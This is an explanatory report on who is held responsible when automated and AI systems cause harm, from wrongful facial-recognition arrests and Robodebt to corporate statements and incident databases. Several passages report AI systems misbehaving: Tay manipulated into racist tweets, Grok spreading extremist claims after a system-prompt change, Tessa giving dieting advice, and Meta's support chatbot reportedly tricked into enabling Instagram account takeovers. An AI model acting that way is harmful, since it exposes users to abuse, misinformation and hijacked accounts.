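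The detective also put Williams's photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the footage but not the theft. She picked Williams. Her choice added very little independent confirmation, because she was mostly repeating the software's comparison by eye. As the EFF, a digital rights group, explains, the software searches for people who resemble the suspect, so a witness is likely to choose the person it found.

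Williams sued. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, from the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him, he alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, and that the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time and had not trained its officers in the risks. If so, the detective had been warned about what the match could not prove, but the police force had given him no procedure for testing it.

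In the June 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed to pay $300,000 and change its rules. Police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result or a photo lineup that follows directly from one, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. They must first find other evidence. The police chief had already announced new policies in August 2023, after a woman who was eight months pregnant alleged that officers had wrongly arrested her too.

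The rules apply only to Detroit, and similar arrests have continued elsewhere. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts more than a dozen in recent years. In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old grandmother at gunpoint while she was babysitting. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she spent six months in jail over a false match made in North Dakota and is now suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. In Nevada, a suit over another arrest depends on whether Reno had trained its officers properly, according to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026).

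A ruling in Kentucky on 6 November 2026 may make such cases easier to win. Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, and spent time in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges that Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence, relied solely on a facial recognition match, although the department's policy treated matches only as leads. Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

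Meredith also refused Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The refusal applies only to this stage of the case. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the allegations remain unproven.

### Which officials and vendors suffered consequences

Richards and colleagues found that few entries in the AI Incident Database include an official response, so most of what is known about individual officials comes from inquiries and lawsuits. Robodebt has the fullest record. The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two senior public servants, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

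In 2015, Withnell had misled another department that was preparing the proposal for cabinet by saying that averaging would be a last resort, used only after staff had investigated by hand. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that the government expected 867,000 interventions over three years, while Withnell knew the department could investigate fewer than 30,000 a year by hand, or about one case in ten. His assurance resembles the defence that a human was supposed to check the machine, but he gave it before the harm and used it to get the scheme approved.

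Wilson had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during a 2017 inquiry. In 2014 her department had obtained legal advice that averaging would require a change in the law, and she did not give the Ombudsman that advice.

Neither will face prosecution. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says that key admissions from its investigation cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial, and that the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Both had already retired, according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

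The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, it reasoned that he had a right to rely on his department's advice. The royal commission had found that he misled cabinet, but in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) treated the new report as vindication. Blaming the advisers deflected blame from him. That may be fair, since Withnell had concealed how the scheme would work, but ministers have little reason to ask questions if they must answer only for what officials choose to tell them.

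The Dutch government resigned, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office until 2024. The country's privacy regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data, in effect a payment from one part of the state to another.

The vendors fared even better. Bridge Michigan links MiDAS to Fast Enterprises, a Colorado company, but the $20 million settlement was with the state agency. Williams sued the city and its police, not DataWorks Plus. Companies that sell facial recognition have a strong defence in the warning that a match is only a lead, because the warning is true and the police can easily follow it. The defence would be weaker if a vendor kept selling to customers it knew routinely ignored the warning.

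The detectives do not fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone very well, because a detective investigating a past theft can usually spend days checking where a suspect was, while Vasquez had seconds to correct Uber's software. Still, suits that challenge a police force's training as well as one officer's judgement, like the one in Reno, are more likely to change what the next detective does.

### Are people less angry when an algorithm discriminates?

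*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies comparing reactions to discrimination by algorithms and by humans. Most participants read about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human recruiter had given them low ratings. In the second study, 770 Americans rated their outrage at the discrimination on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the human. Participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, and this statistically accounted for the difference in outrage.

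The finding is less clear for outrage at the company. In the third study, participants were more outraged at a company that used an algorithm than at one that used a human, even before they learned of any discrimination (24 against 11). Afterwards the scores were 65 for the algorithm and 60 for the human, a difference that was not statistically significant, so outrage rose less in the algorithm group.

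In the last study, 225 men judged whether the company was legally liable. Their support for liability averaged 49 when an algorithm had discriminated and 67 when a human had. But the question was about *intentional* discrimination, which requires a prejudiced motive, so participants who saw less motive in software may have been applying the rule. The result does not show that they would excuse a company under a rule that ignores intent.

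Information about the people behind the software can close the gap in outrage. When Bigman and colleagues told participants that a company known for mistreating women had built the algorithm, outrage was about the same as for a human recruiter (5.83 and 5.85 out of 7). Outrage over Robodebt may also have risen after the royal commission showed that officials had received legal warnings, but nobody took comparable measurements of public outrage before and after.

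Private hiring also differs from public administration. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that respondents held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as by a human. The benefits scandal may have made Dutch respondents unusually unforgiving. They assigned less responsibility when an outside company had developed the algorithm than when the public body had built it itself, so an agency might escape some blame by buying the same faulty software instead of writing it.

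## What companies say when their AI fails, and whether the public accepts it, 2016 to 2026

Robodebt ran for four years before the Australian government conceded it was unlawful. By contrast, a company whose chatbot insults the public usually has to explain itself within a day or two, often before its engineers know what went wrong.

### Microsoft on Tay, 2016

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to sound like a young American woman, and told users that it would get smarter the more they chatted with it. Many of them fed it racist and misogynistic remarks, and it soon began tweeting similar ones. Microsoft took it offline within a day. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

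eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* (2016) reports that Microsoft first blamed its Twitter chatbot's failure on "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". A day later Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised. He still described an attack, but he admitted "a critical oversight" and took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". His admission covers only Microsoft's failure to predict this particular abuse, not its decision to let strangers on Twitter shape what the bot said.

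Some reporters accepted Microsoft's first explanation. TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown* called the meltdown "basically all our fault", and BBC's *Tay* said that people on the internet can be cruel. Others thought Microsoft should have known better. An expert in Fortune (2016) suggested that it could have blocked certain words, narrowed the range of replies or had people check Tay's tweets for the first few days. Caroline Sinders, whom Ftrain quotes, called a bot that users can teach to be racist "a design flaw" and pointed to Twitter's long history of harassment. The critics had the better argument, because the precautions were simple and Microsoft knew that some users would try to abuse Tay. Lee said the company had prepared for many types of abuse.

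Microsoft brought Tay back on 30 March. It soon behaved even worse, and Microsoft withdrew it permanently.

### Blaming a customer or a supplier, 2021 to 2023

Epic Systems sells hospitals medical records software and a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the model had missed two thirds of the sepsis patients at their hospital, while raising alerts for 18 percent of inpatients. Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model.

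This shifts responsibility to the customer, which is partly fair, since a hospital chooses the score at which the model raises an alert. But the researchers also measured how well the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it, which doesn't depend on the alert setting. It scored 0.63, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Epic had reported scores of at least 0.76. The medical press kept up the criticism, and in 2022 Epic revised the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

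The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, blamed its supplier after its chatbot, Tessa, gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders in 2023. Richards and colleagues use Tessa as an example of the failures in the AI Incident Database. The charity was closing its telephone helpline, whose staff had recently voted to unionise, but still offered the chatbot. That May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, posted that Tessa had recommended counting calories. One of the charity's executives called this "a flat out lie", then deleted the comment after Maxwell produced screenshots.

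The charity took Tessa offline, then said that Cass, the company that ran the software, had added generative AI without the charity's knowledge, so Tessa was no longer limited to answers experts had written in advance. Cass replied that its contract allowed the upgrade. If the charity did not know, it was offering a service to vulnerable people without checking what its supplier had changed. Press coverage focused on the charity, partly because it had closed its human helpline at almost the same time.

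In November 2023 the news site Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews under the names of writers who did not exist, with AI-generated portraits. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, said the reviews were "licensed content from an external, third-party company", AdVon Commerce, and that AdVon had assured it humans wrote them. Arena removed the reviews and ended the partnership. Its board fired the chief executive two weeks later but did not give the scandal as the reason.

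Arena correctly said that AdVon had supplied the reviews, but this did little to help the magazine's reputation. Readers had seen the invented writers under the *Sports Illustrated* name, and most had never heard of AdVon.

### xAI on Grok, 2025

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, the instructions the chatbot receives before every conversation. In doing so, it implicitly accused an employee, whom it did not name. Reporters pointed out that Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, and that xAI had already blamed an employee for another change to Grok's instructions in February. Even if the explanation is true, xAI was responsible for who could edit the prompt. The company promised to publish Grok's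 system prompts, review changes to them and monitor its replies around the clock.

In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts", which is close to Microsoft's first explanation for Tay. A few days later xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior" and said that for 16 hours, faulty code outside the underlying model had made Grok echo users' extremist posts on X, Musk's social network.

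xAI's own reform made this easier to check. Since it now published the prompts, reporters could see that it had recently told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that it deleted this line after the antisemitic posts. The scandal did not cost xAI its government business. Within a week of the posts it announced a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Nor did it prevent later failures of other kinds, such as the sexualised images of real people that Grok went on to produce.

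### How news coverage assigns responsibility

In *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) studied which aspects of the event were emphasised or left out in news stories about Tay from April to November 2016. They found that journalists struggled to assign responsibility consistently, and that the coverage was generally uncritical and tended to favour business interests. In their view, everyone who talked to Tay shares some responsibility for what it said, but only Microsoft must account for it, by explaining what happened and preventing a repeat.

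Reporters' explanations for AI errors vary beyond the Tay case too, according to a 2022 study of European news cited in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025). Companies can take advantage of this inconsistency. They often respond to failures by blaming the technology itself, or supposedly irresistible economic and technical forces, according to Brantner and Saurwein (2021).

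To see which replies work, Prahl and Goh (2021) compared 23 AI failures with the companies' statements and the coverage that followed. They found that several strategies from existing crisis communication guides could be effective, while others tended to fail. They also identified a newer strategy, in which a company uses the uncertainty about who is accountable for an AI system to soften the crisis. They call one version "mirroring". As Jimenez Barreto and colleagues explain it, the company denies responsibility and blames the failure on the public's misuse of the technology, presenting the machine as a reflection of its users. Microsoft's first statement about Tay fits this description.

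A sample of 23 cannot show which strategy causes better coverage. Companies may apologise most readily for their worst failures, which would get bad coverage whatever they said, and this would make apologies look less effective than they are.

Not knowing how an AI system produced a harmful output is also a weaker excuse than it seems. Killoran and Park note that investigators of aviation and drug failures can rarely trace every step either, but can still hold people responsible for decisions about design and use. Similarly, people could ask why Microsoft had not moderated Tay's tweets without knowing exactly how Tay composed them.

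### Do consumers forgive an algorithm more easily than a person?

Srinivasan and Abi (2021) tested this in a series of experiments reported in *When Algorithms Fail*. Participants learned that a company had made a harmful mistake. Some read that an algorithm was at fault, others that employees or managers were. The table gives the averages for five of the experiments. Opinion scores come from ratings on scales such as bad to good and harmful to beneficial, and a higher score means a better opinion.

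| Mistake | Participants | What the researchers measured | Algorithm's error | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment firm loses clients' money | 403, about half of whom read of no mistake | Opinion of the firm | 4.55 | 3.63 |
| Retailer's charity advert refers to a "Chinese virus" | 157 | Donation through the retailer, out of 150 cents | 20.7 cents | 7.8 cents |
| Website gives poor couples bad financial advice | 233 | Pieces of advice contributed to the site | 3.19 | 2.49 |
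| Survey software loses students' typing | 177 | Share willing to type it again | 64% | 42% |
| Fiat Chrysler recalls 4.8 million vehicles | 251 | Opinion of the brand | 4.59 | 4.17 |

In every comparison, participants rated the company higher when an algorithm, rather than a person, had made the mistake. A general liking for algorithms does not explain this, because participants who read about an investment firm that had made no mistake rated it about equally whether it relied on algorithms or employees. The differences after a mistake were modest, between a quarter and a little over half of a standard deviation, so the two groups' answers overlapped heavily.

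Srinivasan and Abi propose that people react less harshly to a brand when an algorithm makes the error because they see less of a mind in it and so hold it less responsible. Participants in the Fiat Chrysler study rated the algorithm lower on both mental capacity and responsibility, but this explanation accounts for only about 0.13 of the 0.42-point difference in opinion. The donation study also casts doubt on it, because participants who read that an algorithm had designed the advert still mostly thought a human had caused the error (5.81 out of 7, against 6.29 in the other group). Mentioning an algorithm may soften reactions even when people do not believe it acted alone.

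The advantage disappeared, and sometimes reversed, when the researchers changed the algorithm, the task or the company's promise afterwards:

| Situation | Participants | Opinion after algorithm's error | Opinion after human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment program without a name | 372 in total | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| Same program, called Charles | (same study) | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Twitter's algorithm shows offensive posts | 310 in total | 4.76 | 4.20 |
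| Same, but the algorithm learns from data | (same study) | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| University uses wrong test scores for Asian American applicants | 400 in total | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| University underrates the same applicants' personalities | (same study) | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Fashion stylist chooses clothes alone | 328 in total | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| Stylist chooses them together with the customer | (same study) | 3.41 | 3.48 |
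| Carmaker promises more technological supervision | 368 in total | 4.71 | 4.15 |
| Carmaker promises more human supervision | (same study) | 4.13 | 4.63 |

The advantage disappeared when the algorithm had a human name, could learn or talked with the customer. The company was then about as unpopular as if a person had made the mistake. An algorithm's error hurt the company more than a human's when the algorithm judged personalities or the company promised human supervision. Tay and Grok both had names, learned from data and talked to users, so Microsoft and xAI probably could not count on much leniency. However, the experiments did not combine these features or include disasters with dozens of deaths. They also left open whether people distinguish the company that uses an algorithm from the one that designed it, as the eating disorder charity and Arena wanted them to.

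Companies often promise more human checks after an algorithm fails, as Facebook did in 2017 after its system displayed antisemitic ads. Based on the supervision result, Srinivasan and Abi recommend that marketers avoid publicising such checks, though they acknowledge that the checks may fix the problem. A company that followed this advice could add reviewers without announcing them, or it could decide that reviewers are not worth paying for if the public gives it no credit.

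### Does it help to blame the customer politely?

Jimenez Barreto and colleagues tested the mirroring strategy using an invented airline with a faulty chatbot. They first showed 58 American consumers news reports that blamed the airline, its customers, the chatbot or the developer. The consumers disagreed about who was responsible.

In the main experiment, 586 Americans read one of these four versions and then a reply in which the airline blamed its customers. For half of them, the reply also expressed empathy for customers. The paper describes its comparison groups inconsistently, but its conclusion indicates that it compared reports blaming customers with the other three versions combined. When the reply lacked empathy, the airline's reputation averaged 3.96 out of 7 if the press had already blamed customers and 3.46 if it had blamed anyone else. With empathy, the averages were 4.28 and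 4.29, so whom the press had blamed made almost no difference.

The airline denied responsibility in both replies, and no group read an apology or saw the airline stay silent. The experiment therefore shows that a sympathetic denial does less damage than a cold one, but not that denial works better than an apology or silence. PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis* describes a study by Choi that did compare different kinds of reply. Denial was the least effective. Apologies and excuses did not differ significantly, and Choi infers that acknowledging the problem matters most. That would help explain why the charity's denial, which called the complaint a "flat out lie", went so badly, although the screenshots would have discredited almost any denial.

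### Statements, payments and changes in conduct

None of these experiments measured whether a victim received compensation or whether a company fixed its system. *What Comes After Harm?* by Xiao, Zou and colleagues looked for both in 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, another public collection of AI failures. The party accused of the harm made a public statement in 51 percent of the incidents. Compensation followed in 6 percent, changes to the AI's design or development in 11 percent, and the permanent withdrawal of a product or feature in 4 percent.

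These figures count denials as statements, which is one reason they look so much higher than the few official responses in the AI Incident Database. They are also approximate, because a language model classified the incidents and agreed with human coders about 87 percent of the time on which actions had occurred. Errors at that rate matter a great deal for rare categories such as compensation. News reports also miss confidential settlements and quiet repairs. Still, companies made statements so much more often than they paid compensation that these errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

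Xiao and colleagues found fines, bans, dismissals or similar penalties in 114 incidents, and regulators or other government bodies had imposed them in 101. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Companies mostly decided for themselves whether to redesign a product, and outsiders often could not see what they had learned. Figma, which makes design software, reviewed an AI feature suspected of copying other companies' designs but never fully disclosed the findings. Air Canada acknowledged that its chatbot had misinformed a customer and promised to update the chatbot, but it paid him only after a tribunal ordered it to.

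## What the incident databases count, 2018 to 2026

Xiao and colleagues could count only the incidents that AIAAIC had recorded. Several such collections have appeared since 2018, and researchers use them to measure who causes AI harms and how the responsible parties react. Each entry summarises a handful of news stories, and an editor or a program had to decide whom to name in it, so totals in the thousands are not necessarily more reliable than a single case.

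### How a news story becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a news story or other public document to the AI Incident Database through a form on its website, and an editor decides whether to accept it. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat each submitted report as evidence and the incident entry as the database's own account of the event, so a later story about the same event usually goes into the existing entry. Contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred. Each entry names an alleged developer, deployer and harmed party. According to an AI Incident Database blog post, one editor, Khoa Lam, went through all the records to add these names.

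AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes public submissions, mostly news stories, which its editors review. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an automated monitor that gathers news stories and groups those about the same event. It then uses AI to summarise the event and explain why it is an incident (harm occurred) or only a hazard (harm could plausibly follow).

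Experts disagree about what AI is, so the editors of the AI Incident Database accept or reject reports using rules that they add to as new cases come in. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe the cases the editors find hardest in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. A near miss counts as an incident, as when Uber's driverless cars ran red lights, but a danger that has not yet materialised goes on a separate list of "issues". Harm to society also counts as an incident, even if nobody can identify an injured person. In one such entry, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud mostly to people who already doubted the election.

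The number of entries is a poor guide to the number of victims. If a chatbot gives thousands of people the same bad answer, the editors can group the later cases as "variants" of the first. The Dutch benefits scandal harmed thousands of families but has a single entry, while Tesla crashes had 41 entries by March 2025.

Paeth and colleagues also concede that editors often cannot know whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. They doubt that compulsory reporting would entirely solve this, because logs get lost and companies do not always know what their systems did. One classification scheme used with the database lets analysts mark a technical cause as "known" or "potential". At the time of the paper, analysts had applied it to only 188 of more than 750 incidents.

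### One break-in, three descriptions

In spring 2026, hackers took over well-known Instagram accounts, reportedly by getting Meta's AI support chatbot to change the accounts' email addresses. The targets included the account of the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the old Obama White House account. Andy Stone of Meta said the company had resolved the issue and was securing the affected accounts, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

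The AI Incident Database lists the event as *Meta AI Support Bot Reportedly Enabled Takeovers of High-Profile Instagram Accounts*, and the OECD lists it as *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026). Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the records of all three databases, including those for this event, and reclassified them in *Whose Risks Count?*.

| | AI Incident Database | Allmendinger and colleagues | OECD |
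|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta, "chatbot developers", "large language model developers" | Meta | None listed |
| Deployer | Meta, Instagram, hackers | Meta | None listed |
| Harmed party | Meta and Instagram users, several named account holders, "privacy" | A group of people | Consumers, businesses |
| Date | 31 May 2026 (approximate) | 17 April 2026 | 1 June 2026 |

The hackers appear in only one column because the two schemes define a deployer differently. Atherton and McGregor's definition covers attackers. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the European Union's AI Act, under which a deployer uses a system under its own authority, and the hackers had no authority over Meta's chatbot. The first scheme therefore counts Meta, its subsidiary and the hackers as deployers, while the second counts only Meta.

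The narrower definition works better for asking who could have prevented the takeovers, since Meta had given a chatbot the power to change account details. But it leaves out the people who committed the crime. The broader definition includes them but groups together quite different conduct. On the AI Incident Database's *hackers* page, the listed deployers include whoever posted a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering in 2022. Those people used AI as their own tool, whereas the Instagram hackers turned a company's AI against its customers.

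Other schemes classify incidents by how the harm came about. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, distinguishes six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional. The Instagram takeovers would presumably fall under "attacks on AI systems", an intentional mechanism, which again makes the hackers the main culprits. Hoffmann puts accidents in partly automated cars under "failures of human oversight", a label that suggests the driver is at fault, although she adds that carmakers' design choices contribute to drivers' inattention.

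Hoffmann tested the scheme on 200 randomly chosen incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of them. In another 48, nearly a quarter of the sample, she could not tell from public information whether someone had built the system to do harm or had misused an ordinary one. That leaves it unclear whom to blame, since the developer intended the harm in the first case and only the user did in the second.

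Deployers are hard to identify even with a written definition. Allmendinger and colleagues had two AI models classify the same sample of incidents and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Over three runs, agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 on developers but only 0.66 to 0.84 on deployers. Developers may be easier to identify because a product usually carries its maker's name, while a news story may never mention who decided to use it.

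### Which incidents receive a response

Richards and colleagues downloaded the AI Incident Database on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. In almost 45 percent of the incidents, the same party developed and deployed the system, and large technology companies were involved in 68 percent of those. In 9.4 percent of all incidents, neither the developer nor the deployer was known. Four in five of these involved deepfakes, such as a cloned voice that persuaded a Canadian couple that their son needed money for a lawyer.

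Since 2023 the editors have also tagged some reports as "responses". The tag is meant for official statements of the kind described in the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"*. Richards and colleagues found it on 163 reports about 48 incidents.

| | All 962 incidents | The 48 incidents with tagged responses |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer and deployer | Almost 45% | 33% |
| Neither known | 9.4% | 29% |

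These figures seem to show that companies respond least when their identity is widely known. Richards and colleagues similarly write that a known accountable party does not make a response more likely, and that some of the evidence suggests it makes one less likely.

But a party nobody has identified cannot issue an official statement, so the tagged reports in those cases record how other people reacted. The case of fake nude images of pupils at a school in Westfield, New Jersey, for example, has 21 "responses", many of them from parents, police and politicians. Richards and colleagues read the tagged reports and found only five that met the database's definition. They give the total number of tagged reports as 64 in one place and 163 elsewhere. The larger number fits their other figures, which are that tagged reports make up 3.4 percent of all reports and that 97 percent of the tagged reports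 fail the definition.

Leaving out the incidents with no known party shrinks the gap from 12 points to three. About 14 of the 48 incidents have no known party. Of the remaining 34, about 16, or 47 percent, had the same developer and deployer, compared with about 50 percent of all incidents with at least one known party. Chance could easily produce a three-point gap in so small a group, and even those 34 incidents include many reactions from outsiders. The database therefore provides almost no evidence that companies running their own AI respond less often than others.

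Richards and colleagues suggest that people demand new laws most loudly when existing laws give victims nobody to pursue. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that reporters write more about schoolgirls and film stars than about other victims.

Richards and colleagues describe official responses from Microsoft after Tay, from Google after its Gemini chatbot generated images of racially diverse Nazis, and from Knightscope after its security robot ran into a 16-month-old boy at a Californian shopping centre in 2016. Knightscope apologised but pointed out that its robots had travelled 25,000 miles without a reported incident. Google said its system was "missing the mark" and did not quite apologise. According to Richards and colleagues, the companies promised to learn from these failures but did not explain what they had learned.

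Such statements are rare partly because companies do not submit them. The database invites developers and deployers to give their side, but none of the tagged responses appeared to come directly from either, and company lawyers have reasons to advise against submitting one. A company with no response in the database may still have responded elsewhere, as the much higher count by Xiao and colleagues suggests. Richards and colleagues treat a comment to a reporter as an indirect acknowledgement and note that many of these comments blamed someone else, as the publisher of *Sports Illustrated* did.

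The small number of official responses is especially misleading for incidents involving governments. Among the incidents in which a government's AI harmed the public, Richards and colleagues found just one response, a report on Detroit's new rules for facial recognition. But Michigan and Australia answered for their programs in courts and before a royal commission, and a tag for official statements misses most of that testimony and litigation.

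Richards and colleagues also suggest that companies respond more seriously to harming an organisation than to harming ordinary users. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay but opened an investigation within a month of an incident that harmed an organisation. They call this evidence tentative, and two incidents cannot support a general rule. When Tesla's cars hit parked emergency vehicles, some journalists blamed the company for selling unfinished software instead of the driver. This is the opposite of what Elish's moral crumple zone predicts.

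*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 202 incidents involving privacy or ethics and also concluded that developers and users reported too few of them. Legal action and corrective measures were rare. The study traced many of the incidents to organisations' poor decisions and failures to follow the law, which places the fault with management more often than headlines blaming the algorithm would suggest.

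### What companies tell investors

A company can ignore a volunteer editor, but securities law requires US-listed companies to describe their important risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably care about. They describe them in annual and quarterly reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, and can be liable for misleading statements.

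Allmendinger and colleagues used these filings to test whether companies had warned of the harms their AI later caused. They merged the three databases and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor. They then found 1,901 incidents whose developer or deployer had filed reports both before and after the incident. They used an AI model to assign each incident to one of 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information, and to check whether the company's filings mentioned that type.

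| | Mentioned in the next filing | Not mentioned in the next filing |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned before the incident | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Not mentioned before the incident | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

So in half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next report. In 2018, for instance, a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mentioned no harm from AI.

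Companies mentioned the relevant risk in their filings for 67 percent of system failures (errors, malfunctions and attacks), but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. Alphabet had already warned investors about "harmful content" when Google's Gemini sent a threatening message to a student in November 2024. That same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, but no filing mentioned that kind of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies mention harms to society less often because these harms are spread so widely that they rarely give any one person a legal claim, whereas someone injured by a faulty product can sue.

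The share of social harms that companies left out of their warnings depends on how risks are grouped. It was 98 percent with 24 types of risk but 58 percent with seven broader types, because a warning about chatbot errors then also covered damage to public debate. The share for system failures was 33 percent with either grouping. The gap between social harms and system failures also appears within single companies, so it isn't due only to Tesla, which warns about crashes and has many of them.

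In a sample of matched incidents, almost half of the passages were general sentences such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed", so a match does not mean that the company warned of a particular risk. This is the familiar defence that people were warned, made here to shareholders. In 365 of the incidents where companies disclosed the risk, the passages described harm only to the company, through lawsuits, fines or lost sales. Companies warned about the AI in 58 percent of incidents involving systems they had built and 24 percent of those involving systems they only used.

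### What changes after an incident

Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 percent. In another 23, about 1 percent, the company's next filing contained new wording about the technology, product or harm involved. For example, a Tesla filing from July 2022 named the company's Full Self-Driving feature after a fatal crash.

The Instagram takeovers are a reason to treat the second figure with some caution. Allmendinger and colleagues date them to 17 April 2026 and compare them with Meta's quarterly report of 30 April. They note that Meta had expanded its warning about AI agents without acknowledging that the risk had already become real. Meta did make the warning firmer. In its annual report it had written that its AI efforts "may introduce" new vulnerabilities, and in the quarterly report it wrote that they "have introduced" them. But the news stories about the takeovers date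 from a month after the quarterly report, and Meta may not have known about the takeovers when it filed.

This could affect many other cases. Where the records gave both dates, the harm had typically begun 117 days before the date in the database, long enough for a company to file a quarterly report in between. Using the later dates barely changed the share of incidents that companies left out altogether (47 percent), but it could matter more for wording about a specific event. Still, timing is unlikely to explain most of the missing disclosures, because an earlier study by Chincholikar and Chawla, which Allmendinger and colleagues cite, looked for incidents in later filings and found specific disclosures for only 1.3 percent.

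Companies seem to learn what to disclose from the news about AI in general. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases in which a company began to mention a type of risk. Only 6 percent of the 972 followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous year, and 94 percent of the 972 came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT.

Investors may reward even vague warnings. Allmendinger and colleagues cite work by Jiang, Neyland and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had disclosed its AI risks. If the disclosure itself causes the difference, companies have a financial reason to list every conceivable risk. But firms that write thorough warnings may also be larger or better understood by investors, so their share prices might have been steadier anyway.

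Vague warnings carry some legal risk once the harm has happened. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors by presenting the misuse of user data as hypothetical when it had already occurred. The case concerned investors' losses, and the penalty did not depend on the harm to users.

It is less clear whether disclosure makes anyone safer. Allmendinger and colleagues point to a study of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because mines had to publish their actual records, while most AI companies publish only harms that might happen. In November 2021 Meta stopped using face recognition on Facebook, where a $650 million privacy settlement had won a judge's approval eight months earlier. Allmendinger and colleagues do not credit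 the filings for this or the other changes they describe, because pressure from courts, regulators or the press came first.

### Gaps in the samples

All three databases depend on journalists, who prefer surprising stories about famous companies, and the AI Incident Database takes almost all of its reports from English-language media. A few people then decide much of what goes in. One frequent contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for more articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time. Many of the reports about police technology came from a small group of editors. An increase in entries may therefore reflect more incidents, more news coverage or more work by volunteers.

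Some harms are never reported as events with a date. Hoffmann mentions students who learn less because they rely on AI, and companion chatbots that damage people's relationships. The databases also cannot show that one company's AI is more dangerous than another's, because nobody knows how many times people used each system without trouble.

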